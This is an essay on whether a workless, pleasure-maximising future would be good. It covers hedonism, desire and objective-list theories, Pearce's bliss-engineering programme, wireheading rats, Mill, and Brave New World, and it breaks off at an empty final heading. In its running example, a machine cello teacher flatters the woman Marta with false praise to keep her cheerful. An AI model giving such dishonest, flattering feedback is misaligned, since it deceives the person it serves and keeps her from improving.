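# Pleasure-maximising futures without human work, and the objection that they look dystopian

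## Work, leisure and theories of the good life

A post-work society is one in which people need not work for a living because machines produce what they need. Economists who write about the idea mostly ask who would own the machines and how everyone else would get an income. Even if those questions were settled, people would still have to decide how to spend their time and what the wealth was for. One proposal is to maximise pleasure. Many people find that future repellent, and whether they have reason to depends on the old philosophical question of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it.

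Marta, a hypothetical woman who spent twenty years as a hospital pharmacist, wakes up in a city where machines do every job, including hers. Her flat, food and medical care are free, and nobody expects her anywhere. What would have to happen that day for it to be a good day for her?

In October 2026, Walter Isaacson asked Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and the subject of his biography, what would give people meaning once money had become irrelevant. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*, Musk admitted that he struggles with the question, then replied that people would find ways to be happy, as retired people seem to. He sounded less sure in a remark that appears in iProUP's *Elon Musk dice que ahorrar para la jubilación no tiene sentido* (2026), where he wondered whether people who got everything they wanted would want that future, because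 their work would not matter. Musk moves between two ideas of what is good for people, since his first answer implies that happiness is enough and his second implies that a person could have every want met and still lack something.

### Three grades of future

Discussions of "abundance" and "the end of work" conflate quite different conditions. The mildest is a world without scarcity, which has plenty of everything that machines can make or deliver. Elon Musk told an investment firm's conference that anyone could wish for a castle and a digital superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would make it "as a side project", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*. Plenty does not by itself release anyone from work, since a country could have castles for all and still require every adult to spend ten hours a week minding the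 machines.

In a post-work society, people no longer have to work for a living. This requires both productive machines and a way to share what they make. As a precedent for gains that weren't widely shared, the economist Betsey Stevenson describes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* how output per head rose in Britain between 1760 and 1840 while real wages stagnated or barely grew. If the owners of fully automated factories kept the proceeds, everyone else would have neither a job nor a living. But even where the sharing works, a lot of human effort still achieves something. Marta, an imagined resident of such a society, has to swim if she wants a strong heart and study if she wants to speak Portuguese, and someone must sit with her nephew while he learns to read.

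In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) uses "post-instrumental" for the condition in which that effort too becomes unnecessary, because no practical result depends on human effort of any kind, paid or unpaid. An injection gives Marta a swimmer's heart and the ability to speak Portuguese, and a machine teaches the nephew better than she could. She can still swim, but her only reason to do so is that she likes it.

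Objections to a future without work often apply to only one of these conditions. Someone who objects to the post-work society because she would miss her colleagues might find company in a choir. Joining a choir may not help someone who objects to the post-instrumental condition because nothing she does would make any difference.

### One day and four theories

Suppose Marta swims in the morning, then has lunch with an old friend. In the afternoon she practises the cello, which she took up a year ago because she wants to play well. Her teacher, a machine, praises her warmly. In the evening she watches an immersive film made for her alone and enjoys it more than anything else that day. She doesn't know that she plays badly and has stopped improving, or that the machine praises her because praise keeps her cheerful.

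*Hedonism* is the view that a life goes well for the person living it exactly to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Quiet enjoyment of a book counts as much as any other pleasure of the same strength and length, even though in ordinary speech a hedonist is someone fond of food and parties. If h(t) is how pleasant Marta's experience is at time t, with negative values for pain, then the value of her life for her is ∫ h(t) dt, the total over all the moments she lives. This makes the large assumption that every pleasure and pain fits on one scale. By this measure she had a very good day, and the film was the best part of it. The false praise counts in full because it felt just as good as praise she had earned.

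A desire theorist would say that Marta's day went worse than she believes. On *desire theory*, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are in fact fulfilled, whether or not she feels anything about it. Marta wants to play the cello well, and she does not. The verdict would change if she lost interest in the cello, since on the simplest version of the theory an unfulfilled desire stops counting against her once she abandons it. Many desire theorists consider only the desires that a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, and Marta would probably not want the machine's compliments if she knew them.

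According to *objective-list theory*, several things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The usual candidates are knowledge, friendship and achievement, and most lists also include pleasure. Marta's lunch scores highly. But she lacks knowledge, because she has a false belief about her playing, and she lacks achievement in the playing itself. Both would still be lacks if she stopped caring about music altogether, which a desire theorist would deny. The theory's weakness is the difficulty of explaining why these items belong on the list and who decides.

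*Eudaemonism* offers an answer to that. It holds that a good life consists in flourishing, which means exercising and developing human capacities. Pleasure is at most a part of this. Aristotle gave the classic account. On this view, friendship and knowledge belong in a good life because they draw on capacities that human beings have by nature. For a eudaemonist, the film adds rather little to Marta's day because watching it uses so little of what she can do. The hour of practice might have been the best part, even if she had hated it, but her teacher's flattery kept her from learning anything.

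All four theories can approve of the swim and the lunch. They disagree about the film and the flattery, which capable machines could supply to everyone at very little cost. The disagreement therefore has few consequences for a working pharmacist but large ones for a society without work.

Psychologists use some of the same vocabulary, but they use it to measure wellbeing. They distinguish *affective wellbeing* (how people feel from moment to moment), *evaluative wellbeing* (how people judge their life as a whole, usually measured as life satisfaction) and *eudaimonic wellbeing* (self-reported purpose, autonomy and growth). Stevenson groups life satisfaction with hedonism and a sense of meaning with eudaimonism, as is common in the field, but the data for both are people's answers to a questionnaire. Marta could score highly on every measure. For example, if asked whether she did something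 yesterday that made her proud, she would mention the cello.

So surveys cannot settle which theory is right, but they offer some evidence about what more wealth might bring. Across countries, average life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income per person, with a correlation of roughly 0.8, so each doubling of income goes with about the same gain. Stevenson finds no clear point at which the gains stop. In Gallup data from 132 countries, however, people in poor nations were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared once they took religiosity into account. In Japanese data, *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living, has a weak positive link with income and a much closer one with volunteering. All of these people live in societies that run on human work, so the surveys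 don't show how they would answer if the income came without the jobs.

### What is good for a person and what one ought to do

Hedonism is a claim about what is good for a person, not about what anyone should do. *Hedonistic utilitarianism* is the moral view that one should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting every being that can feel. On this view, one should choose the available action with the largest Σ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt, where hᵢ(t) is the pleasure minus pain of being i at time t.

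A small example shows the difference between hedonism and utilitarianism. Suppose a city has one spare entertainment system. If Marta gets it, she gains 25 units of pleasure and her neighbour Tomas gains none; if they share it, each gains 10. A hedonist can say that the first arrangement is better for Marta and the second better for Tomas without saying which the city should choose. A hedonistic utilitarian must give the system to Marta, since that produces 25 units in total rather than 20. Someone who accepts hedonism about wellbeing but also cares about fairness might make them share. A utilitarian can also reject hedonism and maximise the fulfilment of desires instead.

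Critics of a pleasure-filled future do not always distinguish objections to hedonism about wellbeing from objections to a rule of action. The claim that a contented dupe has a poor life is an objection to hedonism. But a hedonist about wellbeing can fully agree that nobody may rewire someone against her will to make her happier, because that claim is about how people may act.

### Aristotle's looms and Keynes's fifteen hours

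In the *Politics* (book I, chapter 4), Aristotle imagines automation while explaining why households have slaves. He describes the slave as a living tool of the household, and remarks that if shuttles wove by themselves and plectra played the lyre, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He takes his examples from myth, citing the moving statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus, which entered the gods' assembly of their own accord. He does not predict that such tools will exist.

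Aristotle also did not think that a free man without a job had lost anything. He held that working at another's direction degrades the capacity to reason. Ober and Tasioulas reject this belief in *Work, Play, Reality*, although they write as Aristotelians. They concede that much work has been dull and exhausting, and would gladly hand that part to AI. But they regard work as a major source of achievement, friendship and self-esteem, and they doubt that leisure could make up the loss. We therefore cannot judge from eudaemonism alone whether the end of jobs would be bad. That depends on whether Marta would find another use for the abilities she used in the pharmacy.

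In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and he suggested a fifteen-hour working week. He suggested this largely because he thought people would need some work to be content, and he wanted to spread what little remained as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts. People would still have to learn how to use their freedom well, and he dreaded the adjustment for those who had been taught "to strive and not to enjoy". Ober and Tasioulas find even this view too hopeful, because it ranks passive enjoyment higher than an Aristotelian can accept.

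With four years to run, Keynes has done well on wealth: income per person in the United States has grown by a factor inside his range. On hours he was far out. American full-time workers put in something like 48 hours a week at the end of the 1920s, and the average workweek in November 2026 was 34.4 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). That average includes part-timers, so the fall for a full-time worker is smaller than it looks. (People have also taken some of their extra leisure as longer schooling and retirement, which a weekly figure leaves out.)

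Long hours are weak evidence that people value work for its own sake, because people have other reasons to keep working. Keynes himself allowed that the wish to be better off than one's neighbours may have no limit. In surveys, life satisfaction rises with each doubling of income, which gives even the well-off some reason to go on earning. Stevenson observes that a job brings structure, identity and purpose along with the pay. Marta's colleagues may have stayed for the salary, for their standing or for one another's company, and a post-work society directly takes away only the first of those reasons.

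### Promises and figures in late 2026

Many of today's forecasts like Keynes's come from the people building the machines. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has spoken of "radical abundance". Musk said in November 2025 that work would be optional. According to El Blog Salmón's *Elon Musk, dueño de Twitter y SpaceX, pronostica el fin del empleo*, he repeated this to Isaacson and compared work to gardening, which people can enjoy even when they could buy the vegetables. In November 2026 he wrote that saving for the distant future was pointless, but did not explain how the abundance would reach households. On 3 December he told Tesla's shareholders that AI and robots might bring a high income for everyone, as reported in Sina's *马斯克再画饼！比起末日 AI、机器人更可能带来全民高收入* (2026). Yet in September he had argued at the White House that AI would raise the demand for human labour, according to Hilotin's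 *Elon Musk* (2026). Both can be true if demand rises for a while and then collapses, or if people go on working by choice. Musk also sells robots, which is a reason to discount his confidence.

Full automation remains a supposition. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, and employers had 1.09 openings in October for every unemployed person, although young people could hardly find jobs, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The share of American businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on the same survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero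 and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, and the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. The survey dates from early 2026 or before, so the answers may not reflect what the newest systems can do. Programming has changed faster. The AI company Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In physical work, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is not yet in mass production, and the company is targeting the end of 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla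 chips*.

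## Hedonism and the case for a future of pleasure

If full automation arrives, hedonism gives the simplest account of what people could gain from it. Machines could supply more pleasure and remove much pain, and for a hedonist nothing else makes a life go better. Few philosophers hold the view today, mostly because of a few thought experiments, but it has more in its favour than those suggest.

### Bentham's sum

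Hedonism combines two claims, which Crisp (1997) separates in his guidebook to John Stuart Mill. The first is that pleasurable experiences are the only things that are good for a person, and painful experiences the only things that are bad. The second is that these experiences are good or bad only because they are pleasurable or painful. Someone who thought that pleasure is good because God likes people to have it would accept the first claim but not the second. "Painful" here covers everything unpleasant, including nausea and unreachable itches, which are not exactly pains, as Gregory points out in *Hedonism* (2015), but still make a life worse.

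Jeremy Bentham, the first great theorist of utilitarianism, held that the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The value of a whole life is then

V = Σ (intensity × duration) over all pleasures − Σ (intensity × duration) over all pains.

For experiences of steady strength, this gives the same total as the integral ∫ h(t) dt. Crisp illustrates the sum with whisky. Suppose a minute of drinking an ordinary blend is worth 1 unit and a minute of drinking a fine single malt is worth 2. A guest with three minutes gets 3 units from the blend and 6 from the malt. But if taking the malt makes him look greedy, and he is then embarrassed for four minutes at −1 unit a minute, the malt's total falls to 2 and he should have the blend.

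These calculations need a scale with a zero point and equal units, like grams for weight, and nobody has one for pleasure. That doesn't refute Bentham's theory, which requires only that the amounts exist. But it is also unclear what "intensity" means. It could be a plain psychological fact, like the brightness of a colour. Or it could reflect how much the person values the experience, so that if she values a one-minute pleasure as highly as a two-minute one, the shorter is by definition twice as intense. On the second reading the formula is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why one pleasure is worth more than another.

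### A feeling or an attitude

A cold drink, a good novel and a friend's success feel very different, but on the *felt-quality theory* they are all pleasures because they produce the same distinctive sensation. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for this sensation in his own experience and could not find it. In *Hedonism*, Heathwood (2013) imagines a creature that has the sensation of pleasure but is not at all attracted to it, and the sensation of pain but is not at all bothered by it. It would be strange to call this creature happy or miserable, but a felt-quality theorist seems to have to do so.

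On the *attitudinal theory*, an experience is pleasant if the person having it likes it, or wants to be having it, because of how it feels. The wanting has to occur during the experience. Someone enjoying a whiff of perfume may want it now but not want it to continue, because she knows that another minute of it would make her sick.

Fred Feldman, a leading defender of hedonism, also distinguishes sensory pleasure from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. Marta, the former pharmacist, could be pleased that her nephew has learned to read while she has a toothache and no pleasant sensations. In *Pleasure and the good life*, Feldman (2004) rejects every form of sensory hedonism and builds his own versions on attitudinal pleasure. In some of them, a pleasure counts for less if the person is pleased about something false, which would discount Marta's delight in the machine's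 insincere praise of her cello playing. Gregory questions whether a hedonist can accept this, since two people could then have identical experiences but different levels of wellbeing, and many people became hedonists because they thought that impossible.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Shelly Kagan defends the felt-quality theory by comparing pleasantness to volume. A bell and a car horn sound nothing alike, but anyone can rank them by loudness. Crisp (2003), in a draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, replied that people can hear the loudness in both sounds but find no such common property in their pleasures. By the time he published the paper, Crisp (2006) had changed sides and defended the felt quality. The answer matters to anyone trying to manufacture pleasure, because if the attitudinal theory is correct, producing a sensation in people who don't care for it would do them no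 good.

### Arguments for hedonism

Bentham and Mill both believed that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure, and they inferred that only pleasure is good. Hardly anyone accepts this argument now. Parents want their children to be happy, and some people want things to happen after their deaths, when they won't be there to enjoy them. Heathwood also points out that the argument works only with the added premise that what is good for a person is what she desires for its own sake. That premise is a form of desire theory, so anyone who relies on it has given up hedonism as the basic account.

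A better argument starts from how pleasure and pain feel. A person with a toothache does not need a theory to know that it is bad for her, whereas the value of achievement or self-government is much less obvious. Crisp suspects that people prize accomplishment partly because hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members of the band with food and status. He acknowledges that evolution also explains why people like pleasure, but he thinks that the value of pleasure holds up better on reflection. This supports the claim that pleasure is good, but does not show that it is the only good.

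To close that gap, some hedonists appeal to the *experience requirement*, the idea that nothing can affect how well someone's life is going unless it affects her experience. Gregory gives the example of a man whose brother has moved to Australia and lost all contact with him. In one day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, is diagnosed with terminal cancer and then learns that doctors can cure it. It seems incredible that these events benefited and harmed the man at home without his noticing. But the experience requirement is so close to hedonism that anyone who doubts hedonism is likely to doubt the requirement too, and Gregory warns that the argument may be circular.

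I find the next argument harder to dismiss.

Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it, and asks whether this life is any good for her. Heathwood suggests applying the same test to friendship, knowledge and other things usually thought to be good for people. If someone has them but is utterly unmoved by them, it is hard to say what she has gained. The hedonist concludes that these things benefit people only by pleasing them, and that philosophers have mistaken very reliable sources of pleasure for goods in their own right.

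The cases fit equally well with the view that knowledge is worthless without enjoyment but adds value beyond the enjoyment itself when someone enjoys it. Crisp replies that if knowledge can add value alongside enjoyment, it is mysterious why it can't add any on its own. That is a fair challenge, but many things work only in combination, as yeast does nothing for a loaf without flour. The case of the joyless novelist therefore gives hedonism some support but falls well short of proving it.

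Hedonists can also claim a practical advantage. Suppose Marta has one free evening and could either study history or see a friend. An objective-list theorist has to say how much knowledge is worth how much friendship, and has no common unit for the comparison. A hedonist asks which evening would bring more pleasure, counting its later effects. A government with new wealth to spend could in principle compare concert halls with painkillers in the same way. This convenience isn't evidence that hedonism is true, though, and measuring everything by pleasure also causes the theory's worst difficulty, the case of Haydn and the oyster.

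### Pearce's programme

The most ambitious plan for a future of pleasure is the British philosopher David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, over perhaps a thousand years. Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to reducing suffering, but he wants far more than the absence of pain.

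Pearce targets the *hedonic treadmill*, the tendency of people's moods to drift back to a personal baseline after good or bad events. He attributes it to negative feedback in the brain and argues that lottery winners and newly-weds soon find that they usually feel the same as before. On this view, giving everyone a castle would do little to improve their usual mood. Pearce somewhat overstates the point, since average life satisfaction rises with national income, although it isn't a measure of mood.

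Pearce would therefore change the baseline itself. Long-acting drugs would serve as a stopgap until parents and doctors could alter the genes that set the baseline, so that children inherited a much higher one. His favourite clue dates from the early 1950s, when doctors gave the drug iproniazid to tuberculosis patients in an American sanatorium. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, and they stayed that way without needing larger and larger doses. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and related chemical messengers. Pearce denies that the patients were simply glad to be recovering, but their response is weak evidence of how the drug would affect people who weren't recovering from a deadly disease.

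Pearce wants "gradients of bliss", in which people still feel better or worse but never feel bad, rather than the same constant ecstasy for everyone. Suppose that a woman's moods now range from −50 to 50, and engineers shift the range to between 100 and 200. If she touches a hot stove, she drops from 180 to 110. She is still happier than she could ever be before the change, but the drop gives her a reason to move her hand, which she would lack if she stayed at 200 whatever she did. Bostrom similarly told Power (2006), for *The End of Suffering*, that pain has functions, and that anyone who removes it must supply something else to perform them, such as getting a hand off a stove.

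Pearce thinks people with such moods would want to do more, because raising dopamine levels generally strengthens motivation and widens the range of activities that seem worth pursuing. He also points to the few people whose baseline mood is unusually high but who are not manic. He expects people to remain insightful, since stimulant drugs can improve intellectual performance. He blames the dullness of the society in Huxley's *Brave New World* on a badly designed drug.

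His own description of mania is a problem for the claim about insight. He writes that people in a euphoric manic state find it hard to see that anything could be wrong, because everything feels right to them, and he lists delusions and reckless spending among the symptoms. He hopes engineers will combine the energy of mania with calm and good sense. The naturally cheerful people he mentions suggest that this is partly possible, but their moods are far milder than the ones he has in mind.

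The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton raised a different objection with Power, that a society of perfectly happy people would lose out to one that kept its citizens driven and slightly dissatisfied. Pearce replied that happy people are harder to dominate. Charlton's argument would have less force if machines did the work and the fighting, since a country's strength would then depend little on how driven its citizens were. Public reluctance may be a bigger obstacle. In a poll for the BBC that Power reports, 81% wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth, but 72% said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy without side effects.

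### Wireheading and the rats

*Wireheading* means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the activities that normally cause it. Pearce considers it a legitimate choice for those who want it, but it is not his goal. In a web summary, BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he describes endless bliss as the easy part and says the hard part would be redesigning people's emotions so that they could become who they want to be.

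A strict hedonist may not be able to share Pearce's preference for a range of pleasure over a constant maximum. If only pleasure counts, a constant level of 200 is better than a range from 100 to 200. Pearce's main argument for the range is that it keeps people active. In a post-instrumental condition, however, machines would pull a person's hand away from a hot stove and repair any burn, so nothing practical would depend on people staying active. Pearce could still say that gradients are safer in case the machines fail. His other reason is that people want to become a certain kind of person, which a desire theorist can use more easily than a hedonist can.

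The standard image of wireheading comes from an accidental discovery at McGill University. James Olds and Peter Milner had set out to study a part of the brainstem that controls sleep, according to Olds's account on HedWeb's *James Olds*. While giving a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain, Olds noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, spent more than 75% of their time responding when the lever worked and less than 22% when the current was off, according to study notes by SimpleStudy. In later experiments, some rats pressed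 up to 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours (Macmillan, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*).

Olds concluded that the current felt good. Pearce agrees, and describes the rat's experience as so wonderful that it comes before food, sleep and sex. But pressing a lever shows only that the rat is motivated to press it. Olds had treated the drive to get a reward and the pleasure of having it as one thing, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated them into "wanting" and "liking".

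Researchers measured wanting by how hard an animal would work, and liking by facial reactions, which do not depend on effort. When sugar solution is run into a rat's mouth, the rat sticks out its tongue rhythmically, and human babies react to sweetness in similar ways. The two measures did not always change together. Interfering with dopamine left the rats' reactions to sugar unchanged, and in humans boosting dopamine is not enough to produce a feeling of pleasure, according to *On the physiology of jouissance*. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) traces liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" and describes their circuitry as fragile, while the dopamine system behind wanting is large and robust. Researchers are still mapping the hotspots, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) adds one in a region that processes smell.

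So the rats at the lever may have been more like addicts who crave a drug they no longer enjoy than like people in heaven. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the facial test measures reactions to tastes, and a rat pressing for current isn't tasting anything. Some of the stimulation may have been pleasant as well. But lever-pressing is a poor proxy for pleasure, and anyone who used it to design a paradise might produce craving instead.

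Berridge's work supports Pearce's claim that dopamine strengthens motivation, but it undermines his assumption that the same chemistry supplies the bliss. If pleasure depends on small and fragile circuits, lasting happiness may also be harder to engineer than he expects. On Crisp's version of the attitudinal theory, wanting alone is not enough for pleasure. Pleasure requires wanting the experience one is having, for the way it feels, and a rat could want the next pulse without caring for the present one.

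### Haydn and the oyster

Even if the engineering works and the pleasure is real, we can ask whether more of it is always better. Crisp tests this with a story about a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers the soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, popular and cheerful and die at 77, or that of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

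If Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, his life is worth 7,700 units. An oyster that gets 0.1 units a year reaches the same total after 77,000 years, and from then on it has the better life by Bentham's sum. These numbers are invented, but other positive numbers would change only how long the oyster takes to overtake him. If Haydn's life were a thousand times as pleasant, it would take 77 million years. Most people think the oyster's life would never be better than Haydn's, however long it lasted.

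A hedonist cannot reply that the oyster would get bored, because Crisp stipulates that its enjoyment never fades. She might reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about lives that last 77,000 years. She can also point out that her rivals have a similar problem. An objective-list theorist who gives each year of mild pleasure a fixed positive value, and adds up the years, must also prefer the oyster's life if it is long enough. The problem seems to come from adding up value over time, which many non-hedonists also do.

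The story of Haydn and the oyster is also less damaging to the case for a pleasant future than it seems. Nobody has to choose between a short life as Haydn and a very long one as an oyster, and over equal lifespans Haydn's life contains a thousand times as much pleasure. A hedonist planning for Marta would give her music and friends before a warm bath. The oyster becomes a practical problem only if mild pleasure takes so few resources that the same resources could support vastly more of it. This is the idea behind hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources.

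### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill was a hedonist, but he claimed in *Utilitarianism* that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. By his test, one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all of the people who know both would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. He thought this test would rank the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments above those of mere sensation.

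Mill needs a discontinuity between Haydn's pleasures and the oyster's, because if he only counted Haydn's double, or a thousandfold, a long enough oyster life would still catch up. Let a be the value of one of Haydn's great evenings as a conductor and b the value of a year as the oyster. Mill has to say that n × b is less than a for every number n. That is impossible if a and b are ordinary positive numbers on one scale, because some n is always greater than a/b. In these comparisons he must therefore stop measuring pleasure in Bentham's units and say only that one pleasure ranks above the other.

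The view that no amount of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one has odd results. Crisp would not trade the taste of his favourite cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, nor the pleasure of reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino, so the coffee is a higher pleasure in one comparison and a lower one in the other. And if all pleasures were lined up in tiny steps from the most bodily to the most intellectual, at least one of those steps would have to make an unlimited difference in value.

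Critics from Sidgwick to G. E. Moore thought that Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures was inconsistent with his hedonism. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then enough of a lower pleasure should outweigh them. If they are better for some other reason, such as being noble, then something other than pleasure makes a life better, which hedonism denies.

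In 1997 Crisp replied that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that pleasantness consists only of intensity and duration. Mill can say that an experience's nature also affects how pleasant it is. On this view, nobility makes an experience more enjoyable, but only the enjoyment makes it good. If a critic asks why noble pleasures should be more valuable, Mill can answer that they just are, as Bentham must say of intense pleasures. Crisp was not fully satisfied with this defence. He asked why a noble experience couldn't have value even when nobody enjoys it, if nobility can increase the value of an enjoyment.

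By 2003 he thought he had a better answer. Someone who is asked why she enjoyed a glass of lemonade will mention that it was cool and sweet, so quality already matters to the simplest bodily pleasures. If she is asked to compare it with reading *Pride and Prejudice*, she may say that no amount of lemonade could give her as much enjoyment, because she enjoyed the novel's wit and characters. A hedonist can accept all of this as a description of what she enjoyed and still insist that only her enjoyment made the reading good for her.

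This makes Mill's position coherent, but a hedonist who accepts it can no longer claim to measure every trade-off in a common unit, because no amount of pleasure from lemonade would equal the pleasure of reading Austen. It also leaves the higher pleasures dependent on the reader's tastes. Crisp imagines that the angel returns and offers to alter the soul's desires, so that for its whole life it would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. He concludes that the hedonist must accept that the oyster's life would then be better for that soul. This version of the story is more worrying if people can redesign their own brains, as Pearce hopes. Mill's judges might still favour Haydn while their tastes remained as they are, but they could not object to a future in which everyone had come to prefer the oyster's pleasures.

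### The paradox of hedonism

After a breakdown in his early twenties, Mill came to believe that people find happiness only by fixing their minds on something other than their own happiness. Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism. Someone who plays the cello purely to enjoy herself, and keeps checking whether she is enjoying it, will probably enjoy it less than someone absorbed in the music.

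The paradox of hedonism concerns how to get pleasure, not whether pleasure is good, so it doesn't refute hedonism, though some people think it does. Trying hard to fall asleep keeps insomniacs awake, but they don't conclude that sleep is worthless. Heathwood makes the same distinction, arguing that a hedonist can consistently advise people to pursue other things for their own sake if that is how they will enjoy their lives most. Sidgwick likewise thought that a sensible hedonist would often avoid aiming directly at pleasure.

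The practical problem could still be serious in a post-work society. Marta's old job gave her something to concentrate on other than her own happiness, and any pleasure she took in it was a by-product. If she takes up the cello only because a counsellor told her that hobbies improve mood, it may not make her happier, because she has to care about playing well. Pearce's programme would ease this problem, because someone with a much higher baseline mood would feel good without trying.

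## Why a society of contented people looks like a dystopia

In *Gene-Splicers Versus Glue-Sniffers*, Pearce complains that people who hear about a plan to engineer happiness tend to picture either the rat at its lever or Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. The rat may not have been enjoying itself, but most of Huxley's citizens are enjoying themselves, and readers still recoil from their society.

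A critic of hedonism can turn that reaction into an argument:

1. A society could be full of pleasure and free of hardship.
2. Such a society would be bad.
3. Therefore pleasure and freedom from hardship are not enough.

Calling the society "bad" could mean that the people living there have poor lives, in which case the argument threatens hedonism, or only that their rulers wrong them, in which case it threatens hedonistic utilitarianism but not hedonism. Defenders of either view could also reply that the society is less pleasant than it looks, or that readers who recoil from it are mistaken.

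### Mustapha Mond's defence

In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagines a World State that grows its citizens in bottles. Technicians can make up to ninety-six identical twins from one egg, and they sort the embryos into castes, from Alphas at the top to Epsilons at the bottom. They starve the lower castes of oxygen to stunt their brains, because Epsilon jobs don't require intelligence. After birth, nurses give Delta babies electric shocks when they crawl towards books and flowers. The director of the London hatchery tells his students that all conditioning aims to make people like the social destiny they cannot escape.

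Adults work, play elaborate games, sleep with whomever they like and go to the "feelies", films that the audience can also feel. If something upsets them, they take a drug called soma. A young man known as the Savage, who grew up outside the World State reading Shakespeare, tries to free some Deltas by throwing their soma ration out of a hospital window, and they attack him. The police spray the crowd with soma vapour and play a soothing speech, and two minutes later the rioters are kissing one another.

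In chapters 16 and 17 of *Brave New World*, the Savage argues with Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, who freely admits what his society has given up. Mond agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but he says nobody can write tragedies without social instability, and he doesn't think they are worth it. He restricts science because any discovery might change things, although he was once a promising physicist himself. He keeps the Bible in a safe, and argues that people turn to God to console them for losses his citizens never suffer, because they stay young and comfortable until they die. He says they also have no unmet desires, because they want only what they can get.

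A hedonist could defend most of this. She could agree that *Othello* is the better work and still deny that people's lives are worse without it, provided they enjoy the feelies as much. The Savage offers no counter-argument and instead claims "the right to be unhappy". Mond lists what that right includes, such as typhoid, hunger and torture, and the Savage claims them all.

The scene presents a false choice, since a country can have both vaccines and Shakespeare. In a later foreword to the novel, Huxley said the story's most serious defect was that it gives the Savage only two alternatives. It is also unclear how much Huxley disliked Mond's state. Panagopoulos (2016), in *Brave New World and the Scientific Dictatorship*, looks at Huxley's eugenic theories and his tastes in drugs and sex, and concludes that little in that state would have made him uncomfortable.

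### The four-hour day in Ireland

The World State deliberately keeps its people working. The lower castes work seven and a half hours a day, and Mond tells the Savage that he could easily cut this to three or four. More than 150 years earlier, his predecessors put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day. The Irish became restless and took much more soma to escape their three and a half extra hours of leisure. So the state leaves thousands of labour-saving inventions unused and keeps a third of the population on the land, although it could synthesise all its food.

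Huxley invented the Irish result, so it is not evidence about how real people handle free time, which Keynes had also worried about two years earlier. Even within the story it proves little, because the state had already conditioned the Irish to hate being alone and to dislike books, leaving them few ways to fill the extra hours except taking soma.

Mond also reports an experiment in Cyprus, where the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas and left them to run the island. None of the Alphas were willing to do the menial jobs, and within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that a society needs Epsilons, who don't mind dull work. But by his own account machines could do much of that work, and he withholds the machines to keep the workers occupied, which makes his argument circular.

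Two other well-known stories imagine people who really have stopped working. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine feeds them and carries their conversations, until it breaks down and they die. In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), the passengers of a starship have spent generations in floating chairs, watching screens and sipping their meals, while the autopilot blocks their return to Earth. These societies are frightening even without a drug like soma, because their inhabitants have become weak and could not look after themselves. The film is more hopeful, and it is more useful to a hedonist because it shows that the passengers had been missing pleasure in their chairs. When a small robot jolts two of them away from their screens, they look at the stars and at each other with delight.

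### Taking away caste and coercion

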